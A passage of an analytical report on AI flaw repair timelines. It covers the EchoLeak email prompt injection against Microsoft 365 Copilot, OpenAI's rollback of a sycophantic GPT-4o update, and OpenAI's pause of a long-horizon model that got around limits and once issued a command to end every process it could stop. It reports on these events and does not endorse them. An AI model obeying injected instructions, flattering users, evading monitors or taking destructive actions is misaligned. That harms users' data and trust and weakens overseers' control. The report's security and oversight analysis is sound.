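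The AI figure was even lower a year earlier, when Cobalt reported that customers had resolved 21% of serious findings from LLM tests and 69% of serious findings overall. According to the 2026 report, the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings. That number may not be comparable with the 38%, because a few companies with hundreds of open findings would barely affect the figure for a typical organisation.

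The significance of the 38% depends on whether "resolved" includes mitigations, such as a filter or a new system prompt. A company comparing itself with Cobalt's customers would also need to know whether a tester repeated the attack before anyone marked the finding resolved. Timing could matter too, because if AI tests are more recent on average than other tests, their findings have had less time to be fixed.

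Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the announcement of its survey report, contrasts "elite" teams that resolve risks in 10 days with others that take 249. Those times are not specific to AI, and Cobalt has an obvious interest in showing that companies need more testing. The survey also suggests that a company's own account of its speed can be unreliable, since 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently meets its promised repair times, but only 15% of practitioners agreed.

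### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The security start-up Aim Security discovered EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The flaw could have let an outsider extract a Copilot user's data by sending an email. The dates below come from Aim's account in Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), the timeline that Reddy and Gujral assembled from public reports in *EchoLeak* (2025), and the vulnerability record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Some of these sources give only the month, so the intervals are ranges, and they assume that Aim reported the flaw in January.

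| Date in 2025 | Step | Days since the report | Window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Aim reports the flaw | 0 | Immediate |
| 9 April | Microsoft reserves a CVE identifier | 68–98 | Long-term |
| April | Microsoft attempts a first fix | 60–119 | Probably long-term |
| May | Microsoft finds further problems and deploys a fix on its servers | 90–150 | Long-term |
| 11 June | Microsoft and Aim publish | 131–161 | Long-term |

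The response windows start at confirmation, so the true intervals are shorter by the time Microsoft took to reproduce the attack. That could move the April attempt into the short-term window, but is unlikely to move the May fix there.

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Fortune that Microsoft took five months, which he called very long for such a flaw. The May date suggests that his figure may include some of the wait for publication. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the problem to them took time. A company can do some of that work before a report arrives, for example by deciding which team owns a finding that involves the model, the mail program and the chat window.

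The accounts don't mention any containment in January, though Microsoft may have taken steps it didn't publicise. The obvious options were to stop Copilot from reading outside mail or to stop its replies from loading images automatically. Either would have removed a feature for every customer to block an attack that only Aim was known to have.

Microsoft told Fortune that it had updated its products "to mitigate this issue" and was adding further layers of defence. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip certain links and embedded images from outside content, and reported options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These changes break the route that Aim found, but they seem to be a mitigation rather than a full repair. Gruss thinks a lasting repair would require redesigning how agents work, because they still process trusted and untrusted text together.

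A later flaw shows that a repair of this kind can leave similar attacks possible. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes CVE-2026-42824, which appears to be the SearchLeak chain of June 2026. The malicious instruction arrived in a link instead of an email, but Copilot could again send out a user's data in a web request.

There is little published evidence that the EchoLeak repair worked. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and CISA's entry in the CVE record lists no exploitation. In its statement to Fortune, Microsoft didn't explain how it searched for earlier attacks or how many variants it tried against the fix. The search matters because the attack hid its source from the user, so victims would have had little reason to complain. The best independent sign that the repair worked is that Aim waited to publish until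 it considered the flaw fully fixed.

CISA's entry lists the exploit as automatable and its technical impact as "total", though CERT/CC's definition suggests the less severe "partial" for a stolen document. If CISA's analysts rated the email assistant the same way, an agency that counted it as publicly exposed would have a deadline of three days instead of 14.

### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

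In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The fault was in the model's behaviour and involved no attacker, but OpenAI had to go through the same stages of repair as for a security hole. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates up to 2 May, and the company's later safety documents give the rest.

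| Date in 2025 | Step | Days since OpenAI recognised the fault | Window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update | – | – |
| 27 April | OpenAI recognises the fault and edits the system prompt that night | 0 | Immediate |
| 28–29 April | OpenAI restores the previous version | 1–2 | Immediate |
| 2 May | OpenAI explains the cause and promises new release tests | 5 | Immediate |
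| 7 August | OpenAI publishes sycophancy results for GPT-5 | 102 | Long-term |
| 3 October | OpenAI updates the default model's handling of distressed users | 159 | Long-term |

OpenAI used the system prompt edit as an interim control to reduce much of the harm while it prepared the rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version first, overnight, and paying users were due to follow later on 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025). A 24-hour rollback is fast for a service with 500 million weekly users, the figure given in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

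Diagnosing the cause thoroughly took longer. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of these changes added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch. Afterwards, it said it would add such a test, let behavioural problems block a launch even without a precise measurement, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch.

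A rollback could restore only the earlier level of sycophancy. Fortune (2025) reported that experts believed a full fix would require larger changes to how developers train models. The first substantial figures came with a new model, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

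These scores are much better evidence than a statement that the problem is fixed, but they compare GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, so they don't show how much worse the withdrawn update was. They also show that OpenAI now runs the test, which is only part of what it promised. Because the scores were good, they can't show whether a bad one would stop a launch.

OpenAI took longer to close a related gap. In May, it said that its research on users' emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. On 27 October, six months after the rollback, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that the update of 3 October had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80% in conversations about mental and emotional distress. With that release, OpenAI created new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance.

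### OpenAI's pause of a long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a repair to a model that only its own staff could use. The model works on a single problem for very long periods. During limited internal use it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, so the company paused access. It then made four changes:

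- **Tests based on the incidents.** Developers turned the observed failures into new evaluations. OpenAI says that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use.
- **Further training.** The model had become worse at remembering its instructions during long sessions, and OpenAI trained it to retain them.
- **A monitor for the whole session.** Earlier controls judged one action at a time. The new monitor looks at the full sequence for signs that the model is getting around a limit, and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue after checking it.
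- **More information for users.** They can inspect a long session, including the actions the model took and the monitor's interventions.

The pause is containment, and the monitor is a mitigation that could also serve as an interim control while training continues. The training comes closest to remediation, though OpenAI doesn't claim to have removed the tendency. These steps are hard to assign to response windows because the post gives no date for the pause and says only that limited access resumed "several weeks ago". The repair could have taken two weeks or several months.

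Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay. As of 20 July, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access resumed.

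That is a sensible test, but the post doesn't say how many tasks OpenAI replayed, what share of unwanted actions the monitor caught or how often it interrupted harmless work. A false alarm rate would have been particularly useful, because the first version was deliberately conservative and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less. The severity ratings are also OpenAI's own. One missed action rated low severity was a command to end every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out and did nothing, but a team that rated it by what it could have done might have rated it higher.

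The replay covered failures that OpenAI already knew about, so under the closure criteria for a finding, it resembles repeating the original attack. A tester would still need to try unfamiliar tasks to show that the safeguards work more widely.

### Comparing the three repairs

| | EchoLeak | GPT-4o update | Long-horizon model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | No early step has a public date | Prompt edit the same day, rollback within two days | Pause, but undated |
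| Slow | Complete fix, three to five months after the report | First published sycophancy scores, after 102 days | Unknown |
| Evidence of success | Statements that nobody exploited the flaw | Scores, and a measured fall in live traffic | A replay described in words, and several weeks of use |
| Missing from the account | Test counts, and the method of searching for victims | A comparison with the withdrawn version | Dates, sample size, catch rate and false alarm rate |

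Having an acceptable earlier version probably made the biggest difference. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o before it fully understood what had gone wrong. Microsoft could not do this if every earlier Copilot with the same features was vulnerable. The long-horizon model had few users, all of them inside the company, so pausing it was presumably much less disruptive than withdrawing a product.

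Controlling the components seems to shorten repairs less than one might expect. Microsoft ran Copilot, its servers and the mail program, and still needed months. If a software vendor and a separate model provider had to share the same repair, there would be at least one more organisation to find and persuade.

Three cases are too few to establish a typical repair time, and companies choose which repairs to describe. Still, these cases give some reason to doubt a plan that expects a complete fix for a new kind of AI flaw within 60 days. OpenAI could complete its rollback in about a day because it had an earlier version to restore, but it took more than three months to publish its first measurements of a better model.

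### What a customer can do while the vendor owns the fix

The CVE record for EchoLeak labels Copilot an "exclusively hosted service", so only Microsoft could repair the vulnerability. Customers could still limit what an attack might reach. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* mentions two settings, one that uses data-loss-prevention labels and another that makes Copilot ignore email from outside the organisation. Aim also recommends its own guardrail product, but this recommendation is best treated as advertising until the customer has tested the product.

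An assistant that ignores outside mail can't read suppliers' messages, so it is of little use to a purchasing team. A company could apply the restriction only to its legal and payroll staff. For the later Copilot flaw, ThaiCERT advised administrators to review what data people can access in Microsoft 365, so that a similar attack would expose less. It also recommended watching for unusual Copilot search links and abnormal connections to Bing's image service.

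Customers learned about EchoLeak in June 2025, after the fix, and CISA's answers on automation and impact are dated 14 June. A company that waited for a CVE identifier before acting would have done nothing while the flaw was open. Settings and permissions help against an unknown flaw only if they are already in place, and Aim thought Copilot's default configuration had probably left most organisations at risk.

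A customer has more influence before it signs the contract. Cobalt's 2026 survey found that 86% of organisations deploy vendors' tools without proof of security testing, even though 75% rank third-party software as a top risk (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*). A customer can ask for test results and for the vendor's promise to pass on any available workaround before the full repair is ready. It can also ask how long the vendor keeps logs.

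Advisories for hosted services often state that customers don't need to do anything. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* states that Microsoft has already fully mitigated the flaw and published the record for transparency. Even when there is nothing to patch, a customer with sensitive data may want to know when the exposure began, whether the vendor searched that customer's records and how far back the search went. If the vendor can't say, the customer can check its own network logs if it has kept them.

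Some faults leave users with even fewer options. During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI pointed out that users could shape the model's behaviour with custom instructions, but this helps only those who have noticed the problem.

### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day limit

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and delays publication to give the vendor time to repair it. A common limit is 90 days, after which the researcher publishes whether or not a fix exists. The limit pressures the vendor, and publication gives customers the information they need to protect themselves.

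A 90-day disclosure deadline for EchoLeak, counted from a January report, would have fallen between 1 April and 1 May 2025. Microsoft was then attempting its first fix and had probably not yet found the further problems that came up in May. Publishing the full attack then could have given criminals a working method against customers who had no patch to install. Aim held its research back, which protected customers from copycats but also left them unaware that they might want to keep Copilot away from outside mail.

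With ordinary software, researchers may delay publication after a patch appears so that customers have time to install it. Hosted software reduces the need for this delay. Microsoft's fix reached every Copilot customer without any action on their part, so there was less reason for a long delay after May. Publication came between 11 and 41 days after the fix.

The arrangement works less well for weaknesses in models, because many products can share them. Gruss worried that other companies' agents had the same flaw and hoped publication would make their vendors "wake up". Those vendors learned the details on the same day as any attacker who read the research. Warning several vendors privately would be fairer, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

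Setting a deadline also assumes that a repair is possible. If a provider can't stop its model from following hidden instructions, waiting another 90 days may change nothing, while an open-ended delay removes the pressure to limit the harm. Some failures are already visible to the public. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery, so OpenAI had to respond publicly within days. No outside researcher set a date for the long-horizon model, and OpenAI decided both when to publish and how much evidence to include.

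A researcher could handle this by setting separate disclosure dates for the harmful path and the underlying weakness. Suppose an outside researcher had reported the email assistant's flaws. A 90-day deadline would suit the contract theft, which the vendor fixes on day 85, and the researcher could then publish the full method. The distorted summaries would still be unfixed, with a decision due on day 180. On day 90, the researcher could describe that weakness in general terms and tell customers which settings reduce it, but withhold the emails that exploit it most effectively. The vendor would get the extra time only if it had already warned its customers and could show test results for its interim controls.
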